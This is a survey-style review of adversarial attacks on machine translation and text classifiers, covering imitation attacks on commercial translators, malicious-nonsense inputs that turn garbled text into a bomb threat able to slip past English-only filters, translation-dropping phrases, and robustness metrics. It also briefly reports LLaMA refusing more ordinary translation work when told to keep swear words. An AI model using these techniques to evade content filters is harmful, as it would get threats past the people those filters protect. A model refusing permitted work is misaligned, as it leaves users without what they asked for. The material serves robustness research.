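The agent and the gradient search did about equal damage, so the agent's main advantages over the search are speed and convenience. Random errors lowered BLEU by about the same amount, but people rated the resulting sentences as much less similar to the originals.

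Some of the agent's changes were very small. In one Chinese sentence, 40 million voters will choose the seventh president of the French Fifth Republic from 16 candidates. The agent wrote "fifth" and "seventh" with digits instead of Chinese characters, and replaced one common counting word for people with another. The system then translated this as saying that the voters would elect "five presidents of France and seven presidents of the republic of France". The agent attacked names of people and organizations, numbers and suffixes more often than other words. Developers already knew that names and numbers were difficult, but had paid less attention to suffixes.

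An agent trained against one kind of network also worked against another. Zou and colleagues trained agents against a recurrent system and a transformer in each of the three language pairs, then used each agent to attack the other system. These agents lowered BLEU by 5 to 13 points, and in three of the six cases they did more damage than the agent trained against that system. The attacks therefore seem to exploit weaknesses that the two systems share, perhaps because both learned from the same sentence pairs.

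### Google, Bing and Systran

Outsiders can't compute gradients for a commercial translator because the company keeps its parameters secret. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, attacked copies instead. They sent millions of English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and trained a model on the German translations that came back from each. The copies came within 0.6 BLEU points of the originals on news text, and Wallace and colleagues estimate that the data for one copy could cost as little as $10.

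They then sent the successful attacks to the real systems, up to April 2020. In a targeted flip, they picked a word in the German output and tried to turn it into its opposite. In malicious nonsense, they took a sentence with a harmful translation and garbled it as much as possible without changing the copy's output. The table gives results for 200 sentences. Carry-over is the share of successful attacks on the copy that also worked on the real system.

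| System | Flips, success on copy | Flips, carry-over | Nonsense, success on copy | Nonsense, carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% |

Together, the two steps found a working flip for about 19% of the sentences on Google and about 10% on Bing. Even the lower rate is not very reassuring, because an attacker who can try many sentences needs only one success. Attacks on an ordinary model trained on public data carried over to Google only 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks on the copy.

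One flip changed a single number in the input. Google translated "I am going to die, it's over 100°F, help!" correctly, but when the temperature was changed to 102°F, it gave "22°C", which is mild. In an example of malicious nonsense, Google translated "miei llll going ro tobobombier the Land" into German for "I will bomb the country". Someone could use such text to get a threat past a filter that checks only the English.

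Wallace and colleagues also looked for phrases that would damage the translation of any sentence. Adding the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times made Systran's output almost unrelated to its translation of the original sentence, with a BLEU score of 5.5 between the two. Adding seven random subwords left the score at about 60, so the particular word mattered. In 76 of 100 tests, another phrase made Bing drop all the text after it. The dropped text included the invented message "the secret code is HX532".

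They told the three companies about the attacks and tested a defense in which the translator sometimes returns a slightly different translation, meant to mislead anyone who trains a copy on it. In a simulation, the strongest setting reduced the share of nonsense attacks that carried over from the copy to the translator from 38% to 27%. At one setting, the defense lowered the translator's BLEU score by 0.8 points and the copy's by 1.8. Some attacks will carry over whatever the defender does, because 11.5% did so even between two models trained on separate halves of the same data.

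Few of these attacks are misspellings in the ordinary sense. They replace tokens, which can change a word, a number or a word fragment. The results show that outsiders could find weak points in the commercial translation systems of 2020, but they don't show how often a chosen typo would make those systems fail.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, treat translation as classification with an unlimited number of labels. Their attacker sees only the system's final output and starts by collecting outputs for 50 texts. A clustering program sorts these texts and outputs into three groups, and a small classifier learns to predict the group from the text. This gives the attacker an ordinary label to change, by replacing words with synonyms that push the text toward the most distant group. The attacker then sends the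 altered text to the real system, in some tests with just one query.

Wang and colleagues report beating earlier attacks on translation by up to 0.64 on a relative measure of BLEU loss. This is their largest margin in any comparison, so it doesn't show how bad the translations were. Their detailed results for classification are easier to interpret. With one query per text, the attack changed GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's answers 46% of the time on average when the models had to name the emotion in a tweet.

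*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes attacks on Seamless, a system that translates spoken language. Sound, like a picture, can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker avoids a problem Seq2Sick had to solve, that a small change to a word's representation may not match any actual word. Changes to the audio that forced a chosen meaning in some output languages also worked in others, and they transferred better when the attacker had used more languages to make them. The proposed explanation is that the system maps all its input languages into a shared representation of meaning. If so, a design that helps a system cover many languages also lets one attack affect many of them.

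*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) uses attack methods to make harder test sentences, because the best systems now get nearly the same scores on the standard tests. The gradient comes from Sentinel, a model that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it, rather than from a translation model. The search replaces tokens to lower this prediction, while a second model penalizes ungrammatical text. One version allows only whole English words. The other allows word fragments at first, then replaces more tokens to make the result fluent.

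They translated 200 texts into five languages with NLLB, Google's open TranslateGemma and the commercial language model Gemini 3 Flash. On xCOMET, a score from 0 to 1 that needs no reference translation, the average fell from 0.93 for the original texts to 0.82 for the two-stage version. Gemini's score fell by 0.11, about as much as NLLB's, which fell by 0.13. A single search therefore produced sentences that were hard for several systems, without access to any of them. The whole-word version scored 0.86, the same as when Kalikman and colleagues simply asked a language model to change two words to make the text harder to translate.

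The human ratings are less clear. Annotators rated NLLB's translations of 25 texts at 3.8 out of 5 for the originals and 3.4 for the two-stage version, but the margins of error overlap. They rated the grammar of the altered English much lower than that of the original, at 2.4 against 4.0. The search also doesn't try to preserve a sentence's meaning. It turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today", which needs a completely different translation.

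## When a changed translation counts as a failure

An attack exposes a fault in a translation system only if the system gets the altered sentence wrong. If the attack changes what the sentence means, a good system should change its translation too. One of Seq2Sick's keyword attacks changed "a toddler is cooking with another person" to "a dog is sit with another", followed by the unknown-word placeholder. The German changed from "ein kleines Kind kocht mit einer anderen Person" to "ein Hund sitzt mit einem anderen" and a placeholder. The attack achieved its goal of producing the words "Hund sitzt", but *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) points out that the new output correctly translates the new input.

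A changed translation is a real failure when the intended sentence is still easy to recover from the misspelled one. Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*. A system translated the Finnish "Se kyllä tuntuu sangen luultavalta" as "It certainly seems very likely". When one wrong letter turned "tuntuu" ("seems") into "tumtuu", it wrote "It will probably darken quite probably", probably because the typo resembles "tummuu" ("darkens").

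### Source similarity and target loss

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed a rule that separates the two cases. An adversarial example should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. Let x be the source sentence, x′ the altered one, t and t′ the system's translations of them, and y the human reference. With a similarity score s between 0 and 1, the two measures are

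source similarity = s(x, x′)

target loss = (s(y, t) − s(y, t′)) / s(y, t), or 0 if t′ scores at least as well as t

and the attack succeeds if

source similarity + target loss > 1

To count as a failure, a translation has to lose a larger share of its score than the source sentence lost of its meaning. Dividing by s(y, t) makes losses comparable across language pairs, since falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and from 0.4 to 0.2 both give a loss of 0.5.

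Michel and colleagues work through two attacks on a French–English system, using chrF as the similarity score.

| | Lawsuits | July 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès. | C'était en Juillet 1969. |
| Altered source | Ilss le réinvestissent dierctement en engagaent plus de procès. | C'étiat en Jiullet 1969. |
| Reference | They plow it right back into filing more troll lawsuits. | This is from July, 1969. |
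| Translation before | They direct it directly by engaging more cases. | This was in July 1969. |
| Translation after | de plus. | This is. in 1969. |
| Source similarity | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Target loss | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 1.65 | 0.54 |

The attack on the lawsuits sentence succeeds easily, because the source is still readable and the translation is destroyed. The attack on the other sentence fails by the rule, but its scores are harder to justify. Two letter swaps lower the source similarity by almost half because the sentence is so short, although any French reader would understand it. The target loss is zero even though the translation lost "July", because the damaged output happens to share "This is" with the reference, which makes up for the missing month.

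Neither of these attacks changed the meaning of the source, but the dog attack did. By a rough calculation with chrF, its source similarity is about a third and its target loss about two thirds, so the sum is close to 1. This is expected for a correct translation, which changes about as much as its source. For attacks that aim at a keyword, Michel and colleagues suggest changing the similarity scores to check for the word itself. In a simple version, the source similarity is 0 if the altered source contains the keyword's translation and 1 otherwise, and the target loss is 1 if the keyword appears in the output. The dog attack then scores 0 + 1 = 1, which is not above the threshold, so it is invalid. An attack that produced "Hund" from a sentence that doesn't mention a dog would score 1 + 1 = 2.

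### Which score agrees with people

The rule depends on the similarity score, so Michel and colleagues compared three candidate scores with human judgments. They collected 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences, with one, two or three words changed, and 1,200 pairs of English references and translations. Two people rated how close each pair was in meaning, from 0 (completely different, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, and both well-formed), and a third settled disagreements. The table gives the correlation between each score and the ratings. The METEOR metric also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of a word.

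| Pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, original and altered source | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| English, reference and translation | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

BLEU did worst because it compares whole words. In one example, one attack changed "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") to "Puorquoi faire cela ?" and another changed it to "construisant faire cela ?" ("building do this?"). BLEU treats both as one wrong word. Under chrF, "Puorquoi" matches four of the seven letter pairs in "Pourquoi" and "construisant" matches none. METEOR did almost as well as chrF in English, where it can use a list of synonyms, and the difference there was not statistically significant.

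None of these correlations is high. The correlation for chrF was lowest, at 0.38, on sentences altered only by swapping letters, which is the closest of the three kinds of alteration to ordinary typos. The correlation for BLEU on the same sentences was 0.27. Michel and colleagues also report that 90% of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78 out of 100. A pair above 78 can still differ in meaning, since adding or dropping a word such as "not" changes few of a sentence's letters.

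### Old attacks under the new rule

Michel and colleagues then scored three versions of a gradient attack that replaces up to three words in a sentence. The unconstrained version can use any word in the vocabulary. The nearest-neighbor version can use only the ten words whose vectors are closest to the original's. The letter-swap version swaps neighboring letters inside a word to produce one that is not in the vocabulary. If that is impossible, it repeats the last letter. The table gives their scores for a French–English transformer that reads subwords, multiplied by 100, so an attack must score above 100 to count as successful.

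| Attack | Source similarity | Target loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 72.65 | 25.28 | 97.93 |
| Nearest neighbors | 76.54 | 18.63 | 95.17 |
| Letter swaps | 87.99 | 17.85 | 105.84 |

The unconstrained attack damaged translations the most in all twelve combinations of language, network and text unit that Michel and colleagues tested. When they added a score for how well the source kept its meaning, the unconstrained attack's average total exceeded 100 in only one combination, and the nearest-neighbor attack's never did. Only letter swaps exceeded 100 in all twelve, with totals between 103 and 110. Much of the damage from the unconstrained attack therefore came from the network appropriately translating a different sentence.

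The poor result for nearest neighbors shows that words with similar vectors can differ in meaning. One replacement for "pourquoi" ("why") was "interrogez" ("interrogate"), which is related but makes the question nonsensical.

chrF probably favors letter swaps, because a swapped word keeps all its letters while a synonym may keep none. When Michel and colleagues checked this with METEOR, the nearest-neighbor attack preserved the Czech and German sources better than letter swaps did, but not the French ones. They respond that chrF agreed better than METEOR with human judgments, even on sentences altered with nearest neighbors. Their case for chrF is reasonable, but the ranking of attacks depends partly on the choice of metric.

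Scores that compare meanings instead of letters can also miss differences in meaning. *SemMT* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which SBERT, a neural model that turns sentences into vectors, rates two sentences 93% similar although one has "at least" where the other has "at most". Under the rule, a system that translated this change correctly would count as a failure if its score fell by more than 7%. Cao and colleagues found wording of this kind, which expresses quantities or logical relations, in 17% of 3.8 million sentences from news, parliamentary debates and websites.

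### Translating there and back

Lai, Yang and colleagues have a different objection to the rule. Requiring the meaning to stay the same excludes many inputs that a system may well get wrong, such as a sentence in which an attacker has replaced "huge" with "light". The altered sentence is still a valid test if someone can tell what its translation should be. Because it has no reference translation, an earlier method translates it into the other language and back, then compares the result with the altered sentence. If the round trip works much worse than it does for the original sentence, the method counts this as the system's failure.

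In *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (2022), they point out that the second system, which translates back, may be at fault. In the "light" example, the forward translation was good and the backward one was poor. Their remedy adds a round trip that starts from the translation. With u for a sentence's similarity to itself after a round trip, an example counts only if

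(u(x) − u(x′)) / u(x) > β and (u(y) − u(t′)) / u(y) < γ

Suppose the original Chinese sentence has a similarity of 0.6 to its round-trip translation, and the altered sentence has a similarity of only 0.2 to its own, a relative drop of 0.67. If the English translation of the altered sentence is preserved in its own round trip about as well as the reference is, the backward system can evidently handle it, and the error is attributed to the forward system. Lai and colleagues set both limits to 0.5 for English–German and English–French.

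This check discards cases in which both systems fail. It can also miss errors that cancel out. If a system copies a misspelled word into its output and the backward system copies it again, the round trip is perfect, although the translation contains a word that its reader can't understand.

### What a good translation of slang and typos is

Even when noise is natural and there is no attacker, the correct output still has to be defined. Test sets define it through their reference translations, and they do so differently. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) compared the translation instructions for four collections of social media text. RoCS-MT is translated from English into French and other languages, FooTweets contains English tweets about the 2014 football World Cup translated into German, and MMTC and PFSMB are translated from French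 into English. Where the instructions for FooTweets and PFSMB did not cover a point, Nishimwe and colleagues inferred the rule from the translations.

They sorted the features of such text into twelve kinds and the treatments into a few actions. Normalizing means writing the standard form, copying means leaving the feature as it is, and transferring means using an equivalent in the other language, such as French "mdr" for "lol". The table shows some of the twelve kinds.

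| Feature of the source | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors | normalize | normalize | normalize | normalize |
| Stretched words ("niceeee") | normalize | transfer | transfer | transfer |
| "gonna", "u" | normalize | normalize | normalize | transfer |
| "LOL", "TBH" | normalize | normalize | transfer | transfer |
| Hashtags | copy | copy | transfer | transfer |
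| Odd punctuation | normalize | copy | copy | copy |

Under all four sets of guidelines, translators should correct errors, but the guidelines differ on spellings that writers choose deliberately. Even RoCS-MT and FooTweets, which standardize the most, expand an acronym only if the full form sounds natural, which "laughing out loud" usually does not.

To measure how much these choices affect scores, Nishimwe and colleagues put each set of guidelines into the prompts of three language models and scored the translations with COMET. The effect was clearest for Gemma-2-9B. On RoCS-MT, the guidelines from the other three collections lowered its score. RoCS-MT's own guidelines raised it by only 0.21 points, too little to matter, which suggests that Gemma produces fairly standard language by default. On MMTC, some guidelines raised its score by about 9 points, mostly because Gemma then kept the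 usernames at the start of tweets. A 9-point gap on this test set may therefore have little to do with how well a model interprets noisy French.

The same instructions do not suit every system. Of the other two models, Tower produced nearly the same translations with the guidelines as without them, and LLaMA-3.1-8B did worse with them on most test sets, partly because it refused to translate more of the texts. All the guidelines include an instruction to keep swear words, and LLaMA's refusals on PFSMB rose from 3% to 8%. Most of the evidence that guidelines help therefore comes from one model.

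A higher score does not always mean that a model followed the instructions. One tweet in FooTweets reads "Dzeko smiling after the loss, niceeee #WorldCup", and its reference translation ends "schööön #Worldcup". Without guidelines, Gemma left "niceeee" in English and translated the hashtag. With guidelines, it wrote "nett" ("nice"), without the extra letters, and still translated the hashtag. Both choices broke the instructions, but its COMET score rose from 78 to 87. Guidelines also did not help Gemma understand what it had misread. With and without them, it took "stoplé", a phonetic spelling of "s'il te plaît" ("please"), for "stopped".

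Nishimwe and colleagues left out MTNT because it gives no details of its translators' instructions, so part of a system's drop in score on MTNT could come from a difference in style. They report that Bolding and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by having GPT-4 clean the target side of MTNT, on the view that a good system turns a noisy sentence into a clean translation. This standard suits a reader who wants information from a forum post, but it would penalize a system that keeps the tone of an excited football fan, which FooTweets was designed to preserve.

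They recommend deciding in advance whether style matters. If it doesn't, evaluators should use several references that differ in how standard their language is, or a metric that needs no reference. If style matters, they should give the same guidelines to the model and to the judge, which should ideally be another language model.

### Comparing outputs when there is no reference

Many collections of noisy text have corrected versions but no translations. In *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT*, Anastasopoulos (2019) translated about 218,000 sentences from such collections, most of them by learners of English, with the system that had won the 2018 English–German competition. He treated the system's translation of each corrected sentence as the reference and scored its translation of the original sentence against it. He calls this score faux-BLEU because no human translation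 is involved.

He also counted how often the two outputs were identical, and calculated a noise ratio:

noise ratio = (100 − BLEU(t, t′)) / (100 − BLEU(x, x′))

Here x′ is the sentence with errors and x is its correction. The ratio follows from Michel and colleagues' rule. If t is used as the reference y, then s(y, t) is 1 and the target loss is 1 − s(t, t′). The sum of s(x, x′) and this loss exceeds 1 exactly when s(x, x′) is greater than s(t, t′), that is, when the outputs differ more than the inputs and the ratio is above 1.

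The table shows one pair of corpora, in which the learners' English improves from level A to level C. Faux-BLEU excludes sentences with identical outputs.

| Writers | Corrections per sentence | Identical outputs | Faux-BLEU | Noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | 3.4 | 17.8% | 46.8 | 2.12 |
| Level B | 2.6 | 21.2% | 54.7 | 2.39 |
| Level C | 1.8 | 29.1% | 63.5 | 2.73 |
| Native speakers | 1.8 | 28.8% | 64.8 | 3.23 |

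The average ratio over all the corpora was 2.55, so by the rule ordinary grammatical errors counted as successful attacks. But the ratio was worst for text by native speakers, which the system translated about as well as any other. The ratio divides by the change in the source, so when the source barely changes, even a small difference between the outputs makes it high.

Henderson and colleagues' measure, adversarial gain, also divides the change in the output by the change in the input, measuring both between sentence vectors. It has the same weakness, but worse. In one news sentence to be summarized, an attack replaced "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel", and the measured change in the input was zero. The gain was 4,694, and it was finite only because the measure adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Such cases probably explain much of the average gain of 135 under attack, compared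 with 2.2 for pairs of ordinary sentences.

Faux-BLEU also penalizes harmless differences. In one of Anastasopoulos's examples, writing "simle" for "smiles" changed three words of the German translation, but one of the changes was between "möchte" and "will", which he calls practically interchangeable. Some corrections also alter the meaning of the sentence. Sentences with a wrongly chosen noun or verb gave the same output before and after correction only 6% or 7% of the time, compared with 22% for a wrong verb ending. As Anastasopoulos notes, a system that translates the wrong word as written may be working correctly.

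### Consistency and robustness ratios

Niu and colleagues separate two questions that a single score on noisy text mixes up. Robustness is the ratio of the BLEU score on noisy input to the score on clean input. Consistency compares the two outputs with each other and needs no reference:

consistency = 2ab / (a + b), where a = BLEU(t′, t) and b = BLEU(t, t′)

In their invented example, noise lowers one system's score from 40 to 38, while another's stays at 37. The second system is more robust, but the first is still the better choice for translating noisy text.

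Niu and colleagues tested both measures, BLEU retention and consistency, on models trained with ordinary BPE and with BPE-dropout, which randomly varies how training words are split. With 10% of English words misspelled, the ordinary English–German model kept 74% of its BLEU score and had a consistency of 61, while the BPE-dropout model kept 84% and had a consistency of 71. Across noise levels, the two measures had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 within each language pair, so they suggest using consistency alone when there are no reference translations.

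That correlation comes from similar models of reasonable quality. Consistency does not measure translation quality, so a system that answered "hello" to every sentence would get a perfect score. BPE-dropout's advantage on synthetic misspellings also did not carry over to Reddit comments. It scored 33.4 on MTNT from English to French, against 34.2 for ordinary BPE, and the two tied at 45.8 in the other direction. Niu and colleagues suggest that their large training sets, with up to 29 million sentence pairs, may already have contained the common misspellings.

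Later work changed the definitions. *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) keeps the consistency formula but defines robustness as a difference in scores on BLEURT, a neural metric, and applies both to natural grammatical errors. Ratios and differences can rank systems differently. A system that falls from 40 to 36 keeps 90% of its score and loses 4 points, while one that falls from 20 to 17 keeps 85% and loses 3. *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation* (2022) scores consistency over groups of inputs with the same meaning, and lowers a model's score for each new output it gives within a group. It warns that this may fail for long outputs, where some variation is almost certain.

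All these comparisons assume that the noisy and the clean sentence should have the same translation. That is right for "recieve" and "receive", but for "niceeee" and "nice" it contradicts the guidelines of three of the four collections that Nishimwe and colleagues studied. A system that translated "niceeee" as "schööön" and "nice" as "schön" would lose points for a good translation, while one that put every tweet into standard German would look perfectly robust.

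### Quality estimation

Quality estimation avoids comparing outputs directly. A neural model such as COMET-Kiwi takes the source and the translation, without a reference, and predicts how good people would find the translation. An evaluator can score the translations of noisy and corrected sentences this way and use the difference to measure robustness.

Predicted quality scores have their own biases, however. In Nishimwe and colleagues' tests, COMET-Kiwi gave nearly equal scores to translations that were more or less standard in style, which is useful if style doesn't matter, but it was less reliable on the least standard ones. PFSMB's guidelines, which preserve the most slang, raised Gemma's COMET score on PFSMB, which is computed using the human references, but lowered its COMET-Kiwi score. A model that estimates quality also takes the noisy source as input, so a misspelling that causes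 a translation error may distort the quality estimate as well.

Peters and Martins applied several of these methods to the MultiLexNorm tweets and found that language models were more robust to this noise than conventional translation models. But faux-BLEU, its COMET equivalent and the difference in quality estimates did not all rank Tower, a language model, and NLLB, a multilingual translation model, in the same order.

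## Average-case and worst-case robustness

A translation system that copes with the typos people usually make may still fail on one that somebody picked to break it. Researchers can measure both kinds of robustness with the same texts and the same list of allowed errors. The formula for worst-case accuracy given earlier takes the minimum over A(s), the set of allowed misspelled versions of a text s. Average-case accuracy takes the average over the same set:

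average-case accuracy = average over texts s of [ average over s′ in A(s) of 1(C(s′) = y) ]

Worst-case accuracy can never exceed average-case accuracy, because the smallest number in a list is never larger than the list's average. This holds even if common typos count for more than rare ones, or if a translation score replaces the 0 or 1 for correctness. High worst-case accuracy over A(s) therefore guarantees high average-case accuracy over A(s), but the reverse is not true. The guarantee doesn't cover errors outside A(s).

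Comparing random errors with adversarial ones can expose a weak attack. In the German and Czech tests of Ebrahimi and colleagues, random letter swaps did slightly more damage than swaps chosen with the gradient. The worst case can't be milder than the average, so their method had not found the worst swaps.

### How far apart the two can be

Suppose a text has 200 possible typos and each one makes the model fail 1% of the time, independently of the others. The model handles a random typo correctly 99% of the time. It handles the worst typo correctly only if it handles all 200 correctly, which has a probability of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To handle the worst typo correctly 90% of the time, the model could fail on each typo only about once in 1,900 cases.

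Failures are unlikely to be independent. If one misspelling of "beautiful" turns a film review's label from positive to negative, other misspellings of "beautiful" probably will too, while typos in "the" may do nothing. Some reviews are so strongly worded that no single typo changes the label. Failures therefore cluster in certain words and texts, which usually makes the worst case better than independence predicts. The table shows four hypothetical distributions of failures over texts with 200 possible typos each. In all four, a random typo causes a failure 1% of the time.

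| Where the failures are | Random typo survived | Worst typo survived | Texts that survive at least 95% of typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 typos fail in 1% of texts | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| All 20 typos of one key word fail in 10% of texts | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Each typo fails independently | 99% | 13% | almost 100% |
| Two typos fail in every text | 99% | 0% | 100% |

An average-case accuracy of 99% is thus compatible with any worst-case accuracy from 0% to 99%.

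The last column measures a goal between average-case and worst-case robustness, which Robey (2022) proposed for image classifiers in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. A model must withstand most changes to an input instead of all of them. Training for this took much less computation than adversarial training and reduced ordinary accuracy less. The goal suits accidental typos, since someone who makes one typo per message will rarely hit one of the two bad ones in the last row, whereas a spammer who can test all 200 will always find them.

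### The argument from noisy images

Research on images suggests a closer connection than the inequality does. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that if a classifier makes even a few errors on images with random noise, there must be an error very close to the clean image. Their simplest version of the argument needs four assumptions:

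- The noise doesn't change the correct label.
- An image is a point in a continuous space, with one dimension for each of its n color values, so it can move any distance in any direction.
- The noise is Gaussian, with the same scale s in every dimension, so no direction is more likely than another.
- The boundary between the images that the model gets right and those it gets wrong is flat.

Let d be the distance from the clean image to this boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, so the share of noisy images that the model gets wrong is

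m = Φ(−d / s), which gives d = −s · Φ⁻¹(m)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With an error rate of 1% and s = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23.

The random noise is much larger, because it adds up over all n dimensions to a typical length of s√n. This is about 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of images from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs. Random noise of length 5.54 causes an error once in 100 tries, but an attacker can cause one by moving the image only 0.23, about a twenty-fourth as far. The gap arises because nearly all of the random noise goes in directions that make no difference.

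Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise scale that gave 1% errors, then searched for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction, but the formula can still be far off for a single image. For a picture of a panda, it predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, based on noisy copies that the network classified as a miniature poodle. The search found a poodle error at 0.189 and an error with a different label at 0.024.

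For images that already contain noise, a theorem bounds the distance to an error without assuming a flat boundary. If the network gets a share m of the noisy images wrong, with m below one half, then at least half of all the noisy images are within −s · Φ⁻¹(m) of an error. A flat boundary is the most favorable case for the network.

Networks trained on random noise became somewhat harder to attack, and those trained on attacks handled random noise better. One exception was a network trained on attacks against images of handwritten digits, which resisted small changes chosen by an attacker but did no better on noise. Both kinds of training also made networks worse on images with fog or low contrast. On the most severe contrast change, the attack-trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary network.

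### What carries over to text

The assumption that the label stays the same holds for most typos, but not when one letter turns "not" into "now". The other three assumptions do not hold for typos.

The smallest possible change to a text is one edit, and a single random typo is already that small. A harmful single typo is the same size as a random one, so the conclusion that an error lies 24 times closer than the random noise has no equivalent for single typos.

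Typos are also not equally likely in every direction. People hit neighboring keys much more often than distant ones, and a test that uses only one kind of error leaves out the others. Gaussian noise always includes a small movement toward every boundary, but scrambling letters never produces a wrong key. This fits Belinkov and Bisk's finding that training on scrambled words didn't help with keyboard typos.

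The flat boundary is the least plausible assumption. A one-letter change can make a subword tokenizer replace a word's vector with several unrelated ones, and this jump may or may not cross a boundary. An engineer could add Gaussian noise to the word vectors, and the formula would then give some information about nearby points. But most of those points don't correspond to any word, a difficulty Seq2Sick had to work around.

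A weaker version of the argument does hold. When several random typos together make a model fail, one or two of them are probably the main cause, so an attacker who knows which ones matter needs fewer. In tests by Ebrahimi and colleagues, random edits had to change between 3.4 and 4.1 times as many characters as chosen edits to remove a word from a translation. The advantage of choosing edits is therefore much smaller than the factor of 24 for images.

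### Typos in important words

Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) found a similar ratio for film reviews in *Adv-BERT*. They put typos into different words and measured how often BERT still got the sentiment right. They used gradient size to find the words with the most and least influence on the prediction. The typos included inserted, deleted, swapped and mistyped letters, phonetic spellings, and common misspellings from a Wikipedia list.

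| Typos | Most important words | Random words | Least important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 54.1% | 67.1% | 88.1% |
| 7 | 53.0% | 51.6% | 84.9% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

One typo in the most important word did almost as much harm as typos in four random words, while a typo in the least important word lowered performance by about 1 point. The same model therefore looks robust or fragile depending on where the typos fall, which is direct evidence that failures cluster in certain words.

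Neither of the outer columns is a true extreme. The attack on important words stopped doing further damage after about seven typos, because it kept returning to words that were already misspelled. Attacking random words then did more damage, so the best attacker would mix the two methods, as Sun and colleagues point out. In the "random" column, only the word seems to be random, since their procedure tries each possible typo in that word and stops if one changes the label. A fully random typo would presumably do less harm than the 6.8 points in the table, so the gap between accidental and chosen typos is probably wider than these figures suggest.

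Which kind of typo does the most harm also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. Sun and colleagues found that inserted letters hurt BERT least and mistyped letters hurt it most, whereas Pruthi and colleagues had earlier found inserted letters the most damaging. The large number of possible insertions helps only an attacker who searches through them, as Pruthi and colleagues' attacker could by trying every letter. Sun and colleagues limited every edit to what a slip on the keyboard would produce.

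Question answering was more fragile. A single typo in the most important word of the question reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 80.4% to 23.6%. The share fell to 35.6% when the typo was in a random word and to 41.8% when it was in the least important word. Questions are short, so even the least important word may matter.

Sun and colleagues also gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos. With one typo per sentence, they noticed 15.9 of 100 when it was in the most important word and about 20 in the other two conditions. People easily see the typo in "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", but it did not change BERT's answer. "Inspird" for "inspire" is less conspicuous, and BERT's tokenizer broke it into "ins", "pi" and "rd". The test did not measure whether typos made people misread the sentences.

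The typos that Sun and colleagues chose for BERT did much less harm to another classifier, a recurrent network that reads whole words. One typo lowered its accuracy from 85.4% to 79.0%, a loss of about 6 points compared with about 23 for BERT. For the recurrent network, these typos were closer to ordinary errors in important words.

In larger language models, the harm from a misspelling also depends on which part of the text it affects. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found this when it tested four families of open models and some leading commercial systems on reasoning problems. Extra filler text of the same length did little harm.

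### Translators trained on chosen errors

Training a model on one kind of error does not always make it robust to the other. Pruthi and colleagues found that random typos in the training data gave BERT no protection against typos chosen to cause mistakes. For translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues ran the most complete comparison, training several versions of the same character-based system and testing each one on every kind of error.

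Two versions of the model trained on text with letters replaced, inserted, deleted or swapped, in the proportions found in real errors. One trained on random edits, and the other on sentences in which the gradient was used to choose one edit for every word. The table gives BLEU scores for French-to-English translation. "Scrambled" means that all the letters of every word are shuffled, and "mixed noise" is Belinkov and Bisk's combination of scrambling, keyboard typos and natural errors.

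| Training errors | Clean | Random edits | Chosen edits | Keyboard typos | Natural errors | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 12.1 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Random edits | 34.5 | 32.6 | 13.6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 6.8 |
| Chosen edits | 37.2 | 32.7 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 23.7 | 7.8 |
| Mixed noise | 34.6 | 12.1 | 7.1 | 32.8 | 30.7 | 34.0 |
| Half chosen edits, half scrambling and natural errors | 37.8 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.4 | 30.3 | 34.4 |

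The versions trained on chosen and on random edits scored within 0.4 points of each other on random edits of the same kinds in all three languages. On chosen edits, however, the version trained on random edits scored only 13.6, compared with 32.6 on random ones. The inequality would lead one to expect both results.

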